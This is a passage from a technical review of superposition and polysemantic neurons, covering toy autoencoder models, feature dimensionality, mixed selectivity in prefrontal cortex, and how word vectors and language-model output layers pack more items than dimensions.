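Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², with the second sum over all i ≠ j.

The first term is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. With five equally important features in a plane, storing two and dropping three gives a loss of 3. Storing all five as a pentagon of unit directions gives 7.5, all of it from interference. Shortening the five directions to a squared length of 0.4 reduces the total to 1.8 + 1.2 = 3, the same as dropping three. Each feature then has an R² of 0.4, so the scores add up to 2, the most that linear decoders can achieve in two dimensions. A linear network's feature directions can therefore overlap, but the overlap doesn't lower the loss below that of dropping three, and the features remain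 unreadable. If the importances differ, storing the two most important features gives a strictly lower loss.

The ReLU removes some of the interference. When feature i alone is active, with a value of 1, the output for feature j is ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ). If the dot product is negative, the output is zero, which is correct because feature j is inactive. Antipodal pairs work so well because their dot product is negative.

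In a pentagon, the two far features have dot products of −0.81 and produce no false reading, but the two neighbours each read 0.31. A negative bias can remove this false reading, but it can also make smaller values come out too low. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the neighbours read zero and a value of 1 comes out as 1, but a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28. For very rare features, the best combination of length and bias gives an R² of about 0.95, compared with 0.81 for unit lengths and no bias. An antipodal pair has an R² of 1 − 2p/(4 − 3p), which is 0.88 at p = 0.2 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

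### The phase change

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension to map when features begin to share a dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times the first's, and p from 1 down to 0.01. The network can keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both as h = f₁ − f₂.

Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second I. Dropping the second and always outputting its average gives an expected loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). The antipodal code is wrong only when both features are active. Both readings are then off by the smaller of the two values, which gives an expected loss of (1 + I)p²/6. For equally important features, sharing has the lower loss when p is below 4/7. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, p has to be below 0.16. The threshold for the on-off features in the previous section was 1/3,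 so whether sharing is better depends on how a feature's values are distributed as well as on how rare it is.

At the threshold, the two loss curves cross, and the best code switches abruptly. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, the term physicists use for changes like melting. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the paper's basic results.

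One of them, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases and found another code. When both features are important and not very sparse, the network can give them nearly the same direction, about 1/√2 each, and output the average of the two for both. McGrath called these "confused features". They satisfy a purely geometric definition of superposition because their directions overlap and outnumber the dimensions, but no decoder can tell them apart. The missing bias may explain why this code appeared. For two equally important features, its loss exactly equals that of dropping one feature and outputting that feature's average value, which requires a bias.

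### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much of the layer each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature has 0. In a pentagon of unit directions, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so each feature has 1/2.5 = 2/5 of a dimension. Five such features fill the plane exactly.

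They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The average number of dimensions per stored feature did not fall smoothly as the features became sparser. It stayed near 1/2 over a wide range, because the networks kept using antipodal pairs. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular arrangement:

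| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Larger layers combine these arrangements in perpendicular subspaces. Five features in three dimensions, for example, can form a triangle and an antipodal pair, with 2/3 of a dimension for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the pair. Small differences between features distort an arrangement, and larger ones replace it with another. In a pentagon with p = 0.05, making one feature rarer causes the others to shift toward it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stops representing it and stores the other four as two antipodal pairs.

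Dimensionality describes only the geometry. McGrath's confused features have a dimensionality of 1/2, the same as an antipodal pair, because the formula squares the dot products and so loses their sign. A dimensionality of 1/2 therefore doesn't show whether two features can be recovered almost perfectly or can't be separated at all.

### When sharing a dimension pays

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, arrived at the same quantity, which they call capacity. They treated it as a limited resource that features share, with a total of at most m. If each increase in capacity helps a feature less than the last, loss is lowest when capacity is spread over many features. If each increase helps more than the last, loss is lowest when some features get whole dimensions and the rest get nothing.

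To find out which case applies, they analysed a network whose activation function is the square. Its target is a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the features are independent with mean zero and variance one. With the best bias, the average loss is

(K − 1) Σ(|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², with the second sum over all i ≠ j.

K is the feature's kurtosis, the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its average squared value. It is high when the feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

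The case of two features with importance 1 and a single dimension shows why 3 is the threshold:

- Giving the whole dimension to one feature costs K − 1.
- If both features share it with squared length n, the cost is 2(K − 1)(1 − n)² + 4n². The best n is (K − 1)/(K + 1), which brings the cost to 4(K − 1)/(K + 1).

Sharing gives a lower loss than not sharing exactly when K is above 3. At K = 9, for example, the loss is 3.2 with sharing and 8 without it.

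This makes the claim that sparsity causes superposition more precise. Sparsity encourages superposition by raising kurtosis: a feature that is active with probability p has 1/p times the kurtosis of its nonzero values. If those values are uniform between −a and a, K is 9/(5p), and sharing is beneficial when p is below 0.6. If they are always +1 or −1, K is 1/p, and p has to be below 1/3. Sharing can also be beneficial without sparsity. A feature with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, is almost never exactly zero, but its kurtosis is 6.

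A feature's importance also affects whether it shares dimensions with others. With K = 18 (the uniform case at p = 0.1), features that share dimensions can differ in importance by a factor of at most 8.5. The network gives each feature above this range its own dimension and drops those below it.

The threshold of exactly 3 is specific to this model. The model also outputs a single number, so the analysis covers when directions overlap, not whether the individual features can be recovered. Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern of all-or-nothing storage at mild sparsity and sharing at high sparsity in simulations with other activation functions and with the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. The geometry differed, however, because their network put all the sharing features into one large group instead of separate pairs and pentagons.

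### Ten thousand features

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) make the most detailed predictions about sparsity and width. They trained the same autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active on each input. In narrow layers, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the layer widened, more features gained substantial length, until every feature had a direction. At every width shown, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

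Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, while the loss from interference when the feature is kept shrinks as the layer gets wider. With k features active on average, the two losses become comparable at a width of order k log(d/k), which is about 265 here, up to a constant factor. Since k = pd, the number of features per dimension at that width depends only on p, and is about 22 when p is 1%, again up to a constant factor. Although a wide layer has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, the number of features it can usefully store grows only in proportion to its width if p stays fixed.

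Guo and colleagues also give a short argument that perpendicular storage is never the best option for rare, independent features. If a network stores m features on perpendicular axes, it can add another in the direction opposite an existing one. This removes an error of order p, where p is the probability that a feature is active, and creates one of order p², because the two features interfere only when both are active.

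Well above the critical width, the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of active features and falls in inverse proportion to the width. Far below it, the loss grows only in proportion to the number of active features and hardly depends on width. A network that stored m features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest would behave the same way, because in both cases most of the loss comes from dropped features. So the way the loss scales can identify superposition only in layers wide enough to represent nearly all the features, or if researchers measure errors on the represented features separately.

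### Changing the assumptions

The results so far assume independent features, a loss that counts errors on every feature, and too few dimensions. Each of these assumptions matters.

Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to assign perpendicular directions to features that occur together. In one network, two sets of ten features shared ten dimensions, and all the features in a set were active or inactive together. Directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, while directions from different sets overlapped. A researcher who tested this layer only on inputs from one set would find almost no superposition. When dimensions are very scarce, correlated features can also merge, so that the network stores the sum of a pair and discards the difference.

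Prieto and colleagues replaced the invented features with real ones, the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in passages from Wikipedia. Correlations between the words let even a network with a ReLU use the linear kind of superposition described earlier, in which interference reinforces the correct reading. This happened mostly in narrow layers or with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours the linear solution because its directions have a total squared length of only m. Filtering out interference requires directions of about unit length, which brings the total to about d. In a smaller test with twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle, the code depended on the network's width. Networks narrower than six dimensions used the linear solution, those with six to ten used antipodal pairs, and those with twelve gave each feature its own dimension.

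Whether the network needs a ReLU depends on the loss. If the loss counted only the error on one active target feature per input and ignored false outputs for all the others, a linear network could spread 100 unit directions around a circle and achieve zero loss on inputs with one active feature. The largest output would always identify the active feature. But neighbouring directions would be only 3.6 degrees apart, so when one feature had a value of 1, the outputs for its neighbours would be 0.998. The loss would also be zero if all 100 directions were identical, so a low loss of this kind is no evidence that the network's outputs recover the features.

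Polysemantic neurons can form without a shortage of dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. In these networks, random starting weights can favour the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations can then preserve that overlap.

When the features are known, we can see when polysemantic neurons come from a shortage of neurons. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the narrow layer, which gives its axes a special role, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When p was at least 0.5, each neuron represented one feature. Between about 0.2 and 0.5, three neurons had one feature each, and the other two shared three features. At 0.04 and below, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. These results come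 from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, so a typical run may be less tidy.

### Results on the six tests

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent feature list | pass | The researchers generated the features, which vary independently in the main experiments |
| Overlap | pass | The weights give the dot products directly |
| Joint recovery | pass for sparse features | One decoder reads all the stored features; at p = 0.2, two antipodal pairs give an R² of 0.88 for each feature |
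| Count above width | pass | Two dimensions hold four or five readable features |
| Predicted dependence on sparsity and width | pass | Sharing begins as features become sparse, and interference shrinks as the layer widens |
| Use by the network | pass, but easily | The decoder is part of the network, but the network only has to copy its input |

These networks show that ordinary training can produce superposition in the strong sense. The last test is the weakest because no later computation depends on the features. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute absolute values, which is a more demanding case.

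*Toy Models of Superposition* expected superposition to carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons and perhaps a link to adversarial attacks. It was much less sure about the geometry and how it develops during training, and said the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true". Later work has supported this caution by showing that the pairs and pentagons change with the activation function, the loss and the correlations between features.

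The evidence in "Toy Models of Superposition" that real networks resemble the toy ones came mainly from neurons. In the vision network InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer. They are also very common in the first MLP layer of language models, which may have to distinguish many rare meanings of the same word. Both observations fit the theory, but neither involved measuring how rare the features were or whether their directions overlapped. The first open question the paper lists is whether there is a statistical test for superposition.

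## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, in networks and in cortex

Researchers don't choose the features of a trained vision or language network, so the first evidence for superposition in real networks came from examining individual neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation that one neuron can respond to unrelated things to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, which fire for several kinds of input. In 2017, Olah and two co-authors visualized a neuron that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and suggested that neurons might be the wrong units for understanding a network.

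### A neuron for cats and cars

The best-known case is neuron 4e:55 of the vision network InceptionV1, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described in *Zoom In*. It fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these had some subtle visual property in common, the group used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to make a neuron fire more. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property.

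Language models need a similar check. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that make a neuron look polysemantic may all contain the same word. For example, a neuron that fires on both river banks and savings banks may respond to the word "bank". It would represent one feature, so it would not be evidence for superposition.

The argument from mixed neurons to superposition relies on a second finding in InceptionV1. In layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The weights into the next layer spread this car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and that layer has no pure car detector. Olah and colleagues inferred that the network mixes features "deliberately", to save neurons, and that later layers can still separate cars from dogs because the two rarely appear together.

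This finding rules out the explanation that the network can't detect cars without also processing dogs, because the network had a clean car signal before mixing it. But the next layer is slightly wider than mixed4c (528 channels against 512), so the network didn't have to fit the same features into less space. The next layer may need to hold more features, but nobody counted them.

Rotation is a less likely explanation here than in a layer without a ReLU, because a ReLU would erase the negative activations that the 45-degree rotation relies on. If features only raise activations from zero, their directions have no negative entries, so any two that share a neuron, such as cat and car, have a positive dot product and must overlap. The cat and car directions could still be orthogonal if one of them lowered the activation of a second neuron that the other raised. So a neuron like 4e:55 is fairly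 good evidence for overlap, but it doesn't show whether the layer has more features than neurons.

### Mixed neurons with room to spare

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) describes mixing that arises even when a network has enough neurons. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity because it starts by chance, in the random initial weights. The group's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism with an autoencoder much like the one Elhage and colleagues used.

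The network has d features and m neurons, with m at least as large as d. Each training input contains a single feature with a value of 1, and the output is ReLU(WᵀWf). A penalty of strength λ on the absolute values of the hidden activations encourages sparse activity. When feature i is present, the hidden activations are just its direction wᵢ, so its share of the loss is

(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ Σ |wᵢₖ|,

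where the first sum runs over the other features and the second over the neurons. The output is perfect if every direction has length one and no two have a positive dot product. Two features on separate neurons meet this condition. So do two features on the same neuron with opposite signs.

Training begins with random directions, each spread over all the neurons. The first term of the loss makes every entry of wᵢ grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every entry by the same fixed amount. Ignoring constant factors, an entry therefore grows only if it exceeds λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²). This threshold rises as the length of wᵢ approaches one, so one entry after another falls below it and shrinks to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature. This is usually the neuron on which the feature had its largest starting weight.

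Two given features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and training drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of mixed neurons is about

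d(d − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ d²/(4m).

The group trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of mixed neurons roughly followed this formula. The formula predicts 64 mixed neurons in the narrowest network, a quarter of the layer, and 4 in the widest, which has sixteen neurons per feature. The expected number does not fall to one until the layer has about 16,000 neurons.

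Lecomte et al. found that noise in the activations can replace the penalty. The noise has to treat the neuron axes differently from other directions, because noise that is the same in every direction gives no neuron an advantage. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is noise of this kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists dropout as another possible source of polysemantic neurons, because it encourages a network to store features redundantly.

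The main weakness of the experiment is that two features never occur together. If they did, features with opposite signs on one neuron would cancel and the network would lose both. A reader of the preliminary report predicted that mixing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred independently and often enough. The group agreed that the result depends on features not occurring together, but replied that most unrelated features very rarely do, which seems reasonable for features such as cats' whiskers and car bonnets.

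These mixed neurons meet the weak definition of superposition, since the paired directions have a dot product of −1 and a ReLU decoder can recover both features. In the narrowest network, about 128 features share neurons, which gives a packing degree of 0.5. But no network in the experiment has more features than neurons. Features also continue to share neurons long after the shortage ends, so a mixed neuron in a trained model is weak evidence that the model lacked capacity.

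### Patterns in random directions

Researchers usually decide what a neuron responds to by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this method on BERT, an early language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and took the final 768-coordinate activation vector representing each whole sentence. Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences, with each set drawn from a single dataset. The sentences in a set either had the highest values on one coordinate, lay furthest along a random direction, or were chosen at random. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

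| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| A random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| Chance | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

With so few sets, a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points between coordinates and random directions could have gone unnoticed. Some similarity is also expected because no activation function acts on these coordinates separately, so the result may not apply to the neurons inside BERT's MLP layers.

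The patterns changed with the dataset. Coordinate 221 appeared to detect questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset and sentences about dated historical events in another. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster and resemble each other. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so each has a different cluster at the far end.

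This makes it risky to count features by counting interpretable directions. If 82% of random directions seem meaningful, a researcher who tried a million of them would find about 820,000 "features" in a space of 768 dimensions. By that count, almost any layer would appear to use superposition.

Some of BERT's directions do have a stable relation to words. The researchers divided each dataset into five bins by a coordinate's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one bin to the next. In any one dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of the coordinate–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, which chance would almost never produce.

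### Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists were also puzzled by some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in planning and working memory. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) proposed an explanation for them that does not involve a shortage of neurons.

They analysed recordings of 237 neurons from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. The two pictures were always different and came from a set of four, so there were twelve possible sequences. In one version of the task, the monkey judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other, it looked at the two remembered pictures in the right order. With twelve sequences in each version, there were 24 conditions.

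Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in a particular version of the task. This is called nonlinear mixed selectivity because the response isn't the sum of a response to the picture and a response to the task. The polytope paper treats mixed selectivity as the neuroscientists' name for polysemanticity, but the two can differ. A neuron that fires on cats or cars responds to either of two unrelated things, while a neuron that fires only for a certain picture during a certain task needs both at once.

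Nonlinear mixing helps a later neuron that can only take a weighted sum and apply a threshold. Let x be 1 in the recall version of the task and 0 in the other, and let y be 1 if the first picture was a flower and 0 otherwise. If one neuron carries x and another carries y, no threshold on a weighted sum of the two can pick out the cases where exactly one is 1. Thorpe's semi-local code had the same problem with black circles and white triangles. Adding a third neuron that carries the product xy solves the problem, because x + y − 2xy is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1, and 0 otherwise.

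24 conditions can be divided into two groups in 2²⁴ ways, or about 16.8 million. If the average activity patterns of the conditions span 24 dimensions, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity can produce any division, because finding the weights means solving 24 independent equations. But if each neuron responds to only one variable, the patterns span at most eight dimensions: one for the task, three for each picture and one for the overall average. A weighted sum can then produce at most 781,312 of the divisions, less than 5%, according to a formula Thomas Cover published in 1965.

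Rigotti and colleagues used this relation in reverse to estimate dimensionality. They trained linear classifiers on many random divisions of the conditions and counted how many reached a set accuracy on new trials. To simulate a larger population, they added copies of the recorded neurons' responses with the pictures relabelled. The estimate rose close to its maximum of 24, but stayed far below it for a simulated population in which each neuron responded to one variable. The relabelling assumes that the brain contains similar neurons for every picture, so the estimate for large populations is partly an extrapolation.

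When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the dimensionality fell, even though the pictures' identities could still be decoded. A mouse study, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, found neurons that nonlinearly mixed a memory with what the animal saw. These neurons were in a network of cortical areas that the mice needed to do the task accurately. Both results suggest that the brain uses the mixed code, but neither study changed the mixing alone to test whether behaviour changed too.

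None of this is packing, because these neurons spread three variables over more dimensions than the variables need. Even if each of the 24 conditions counts as a feature, there are about ten recorded neurons per feature. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* proposes that mixed codes also reduce decoding errors when neurons are noisy, a benefit that doesn't require a shortage of neurons either.

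Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) come closer to arguing from capacity. Training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells, so if each cell served only one task, two or three tasks would use up all the cells in the area. They conclude that cells must serve several tasks. However, tasks can share cells without sharing dimensions. If each task used 24 dimensions, a million neurons could represent more than 40,000 tasks in mutually orthogonal subspaces, with every neuron taking part in every task.

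Some of the mixing may also be accidental, as in Lecomte's networks. Simple models in which neurons receive fixed random connections produce mixed selectivity without any training. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found that such models explain only part of the prefrontal data, and that reproducing the rest requires a learning rule that adjusts the connections. But learning doesn't always increase mixing. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, the dimensionality of prefrontal activity fell as two macaques learned to combine a colour and a shape. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas it compares.

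### When each stimulus has to be read separately

Mixing can also be harmful. In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, Orhan and Ma (2015) studied what happens when the brain has to recover each of several objects present at once. In recordings, a neuron's response to two objects is often close to a weighted average of its responses to each alone.

A simplified version with two neurons shows the problem. Suppose they carry

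a = (1 − w)s₁ + w s₂ and b = w s₁ + (1 − w)s₂,

plus independent noise of equal strength, where s₁ and s₂ are the properties to recover. Solving for s₁ multiplies the variance of the noise by

((1 − w)² + w²)/(1 − 2w)².

This is 1 without mixing, 2.5 for w = 0.25 and 13 for w = 0.4. At w = 0.5, both neurons carry the same average, so no decoder can separate the objects.

In Orhan and Ma's more realistic models, common forms of mixing usually did more damage than a large drop in response strength or a large increase in noise. The damage grew with the number of objects. They suggest that attention helps mainly by making neurons respond to one object at a time. Mixing did less harm when its weights varied from neuron to neuron, and they derived conditions under which it does no harm. The 45-degree rotation is a simple example of harmless mixing, because decoding it leaves the noise variance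 unchanged.

So whether mixing helps depends on the task. Nonlinear mixing lets a later neuron make more kinds of decisions about a combination of features, while averaging makes the individual features harder to read. Experiments on superposition have to measure how well individual features can be read when several are present at once.

### What a recording would have to show

The evidence from networks and cortex leaves different tests unmet:

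| Test | Mixed neurons in InceptionV1 | Lecomte's networks | Prefrontal recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent feature list | fail: the list comes from the neurons' preferred images | partly: known features, but never two at once | pass for the task variables |
| Overlap | likely, but not measured | pass | not measured |
| Joint recovery | not tested | pass, one feature at a time | partly: decoders read the variables, but not as part of a larger set |
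| Count above width | not tested | fail | fail |
| Predicted dependence on sparsity and width | not tested | fail: sharing persists with neurons to spare | not tested |
| Use by the network | partly: the weights show where the car signal goes | pass, but easily | suggestive: the code changes on errors |

Finding more features than recorded neurons would not be enough to show superposition in a brain, because a recording usually covers a tiny sample of the neurons. Suppose a million neurons hold 1,000 features in orthogonal directions, each spread over the whole population. An electrode array that records 200 neurons captures only 200 entries of each direction. These shortened directions have to overlap, typically by about 0.07. If only a few features are active at a time and the noise is low, a sparse decoder could recover all 1,000. The experimenter would then find five features per recorded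 neuron, although the full population has no superposition.

The recording therefore has to include nearly every neuron that carries the signal. This is more realistic in a small nervous system, such as the 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans*, or at a bottleneck that all the information must pass through. In a larger area, researchers could check whether the overlap keeps shrinking as they record more neurons. It would continue towards zero if the features were orthogonal and level off if they were in superposition, but the difference might not appear until the recording covered much of the area.

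The neurons also have to be recorded at the same time. The macaque study of colour and shape recorded its 376 neurons over many sessions. Such data can be used to measure average responses, but not how well one decoder reads several features on a single trial.

For a population of 300 neurons, the experiment would need more than 300 features that can vary separately, far more than the ten task and picture values in Rigotti and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would present random combinations of a few features at a time, fit one decoder to some combinations and test it on others. If the code is superposed, the decoder's errors on one feature should grow with the number of other features present, and grow most when their directions overlap with that feature's direction. Stimulating the neurons along one feature's direction should also make the animal behave as if that feature were present,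 with small errors towards features whose directions overlap with it.

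## Word vectors and output layers with more words than dimensions

A table of word vectors has one vector per word, and a language model's output layer has one per token (a word or a piece of a word), so the number of items is known, unlike in a brain area or a hidden layer. Both usually have tens of thousands of vectors in a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions, so some of the vectors must overlap. Whether this is superposition depends on whether words are features and how accurately a decoder can recover them.

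### Ambiguous words as weighted sums

The word "tie" can mean a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening, but a standard embedding gives it only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is close to a weighted sum of sense vectors:

v_tie ≈ α₁v_tie1 + α₂v_tie2 + α₃v_tie3

The sense vectors are the ones that training would produce if someone first replaced each "tie" in the text with "tie1", "tie2" or "tie3".

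Their explanation starts from a simple model of text. Each short window of text has a topic, represented by a random vector c, and each word w appears in the window with probability proportional to exp(c·v_w). Words whose vectors point towards the topic are therefore more likely. In this model, a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it, so each sense is weighted by its share of the word's uses. If 70% of the uses of "tie" refer to the garment, 70% of the windows in that average are about clothes, and the garment sense gets a weight of 0.7.

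To test the linear transformation, the group fitted it on two thirds of the vocabulary and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining third. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the real vectors, compared with 0.58 for the untransformed averages.

They tested the weighted sum with artificial ambiguous words. They replaced both members of each pair of unrelated words with one new word throughout Wikipedia, then trained vectors for the new words. With ten pairs, the trained vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7. For real ambiguous words, they built sense vectors from WordNet's dictionary definitions and example sentences. The cosine between a word's vector and the space spanned by its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76. In 300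 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and the space spanned by three sense vectors would be about 0.1.

These tests support the idea that contributions add up, but they don't show that the table holds more features than dimensions. Suppose each word's vector lists how often it occurs near every other word, with one dimension per word. The vector for an artificial word is then exactly the sum of the vectors for the two words it replaced, even though there are plenty of dimensions. The test results are still interesting because the training methods are nonlinear and could have destroyed this additivity. They show superposition in Modell's loose sense, which means that contributions add up.

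### Two thousand atoms in 300 dimensions

The equation for "tie" isn't enough to identify the senses, because infinitely many sets of vectors have the same weighted sum. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for directions that many words share. The direction for the garment sense of "tie", for example, should also contribute to the vectors for "trousers" and "blouse". They used sparse coding to find a set of directions, called atoms of discourse, and to approximate every word's vector as a weighted sum of at most five atoms. The algorithm alternates between choosing the atoms for each word and adjusting the atoms to reduce the remaining error.

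The word vectors had 300 dimensions and came from a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens. About 2,000 atoms worked best. When the group repeated the procedure from different random starts, many of the same atoms came back, and merging the atoms from different runs gave a set of about the same size. About 100 atoms seemed to have no meaning. For "tie", the five atoms had these nearest words:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
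- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The last is a mistake, and the paper reports that the last atom or two are often wrong.

To measure how well the method recovers senses, the group devised a "police lineup" test using 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 senses, each described by eight related words. For each word, the algorithm received twenty senses, some of which belonged to other words, and had to pick out the right ones. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as good as non-native English speakers. Random choices would score about 18% and 20%. However, the score doesn't measure how well the atoms alone can be decoded, because the algorithm also used the word's whole vector and its inflected forms. It used these because 2,000 atoms are too coarse to separate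 all the senses in WordNet.

If the atoms are features, the table has 6.7 features per dimension. In principle, 300 dimensions are plenty, because with five active atoms out of 2,000, the formula k log(d/k) gives a width of about 30, up to a constant factor. But the fit is only approximate, and rare senses have little weight. For example, a sense that accounts for 5% of a word's uses has a weight of 0.05. If it is orthogonal to the main sense and equally long, its cosine with the word's vector is only about 0.05, slightly less than the typical overlap of 0.058 between random directions in 300 dimensions.

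The number of features also depends on what one counts. The vocabulary had roughly 67,000 words, so counting words instead of atoms would give more than 200 features per dimension. But in the sparse coding result, each word is a combination of a few atoms from a much smaller set, which suggests that words are not the basic units.

### Tokens as features

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats each token in the vocabulary as a feature and uses superposition to explain why larger language models perform better.

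A language model's last hidden layer produces a vector h with m dimensions. The output layer has a vector w_v for each token v and computes the token's score, or logit, as w_v·h. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Liu and colleagues examined this layer in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No token's vector had zero length. Since the tokens far outnumber the dimensions, they concluded that the models are in "strong superposition", with every token represented. They also rescaled the vectors to length one and found that the average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, although the data were too noisy to fit a line.

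Both measurements are weak tests, because an untrained output layer with random weights would also have vectors of nonzero length and an average squared overlap of 1/m. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 768, random vectors give an average of 0.00130, barely above the general lower bound of 0.00128. The overlap measurement does show that training hasn't squeezed all the tokens into a narrow part of the space, which would have made the overlap larger.

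A layer could match both measurements without any superposition among its underlying features. Suppose the last hidden layer has sixteen neurons, and each carries one feature with a value of +1 or −1. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, so each token can have its own pattern of signs as its output vector. These vectors all have the same nonzero length, and their average squared overlap is almost exactly 1/16, or 1/m. Yet the layer holds only sixteen features, all orthogonal. If h is four times a token's pattern, that token gets a probability of 99.5%. The disagreement over Thorpe's four-neuron code recurs here on a larger scale, because counting tokens as features gives 4,096 per neuron, while counting signs gives one.

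### Fifty thousand tokens on a circle

Tokens are easy to pack into a few dimensions because only one token comes next at each position. If the decoder only has to pick the token with the largest logit (the argmax), two dimensions are enough for any vocabulary.

A circle can hold 50,000 equally spaced token vectors of length one, like the 100 feature directions in the earlier toy example. When h has length one and points along a token's vector, that token has a logit of 1 and its two neighbours have logits of about 0.999999992. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic would round all three to 1, making a tie. With unlimited precision, h would need a length of about 670 million to give that token a probability of 99%. So a claim that a layer represents 50,000 tokens in m dimensions means little without a stated accuracy and a limit on the size of the activations.

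Predicting real language also requires giving high probability to more than one token. After "I like", for example, both "cats" and "dogs" are plausible. On the circle, the second most likely token is always a neighbour of the most likely one, so "cats" and "dogs" can be the top two only if they are adjacent.

Two more dimensions remove this restriction. Give the token at angle θ the vector (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ). For any two tokens, at angles a and b, some h produces the logits

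−(1 − cos(θ − a))(1 − cos(θ − b)),

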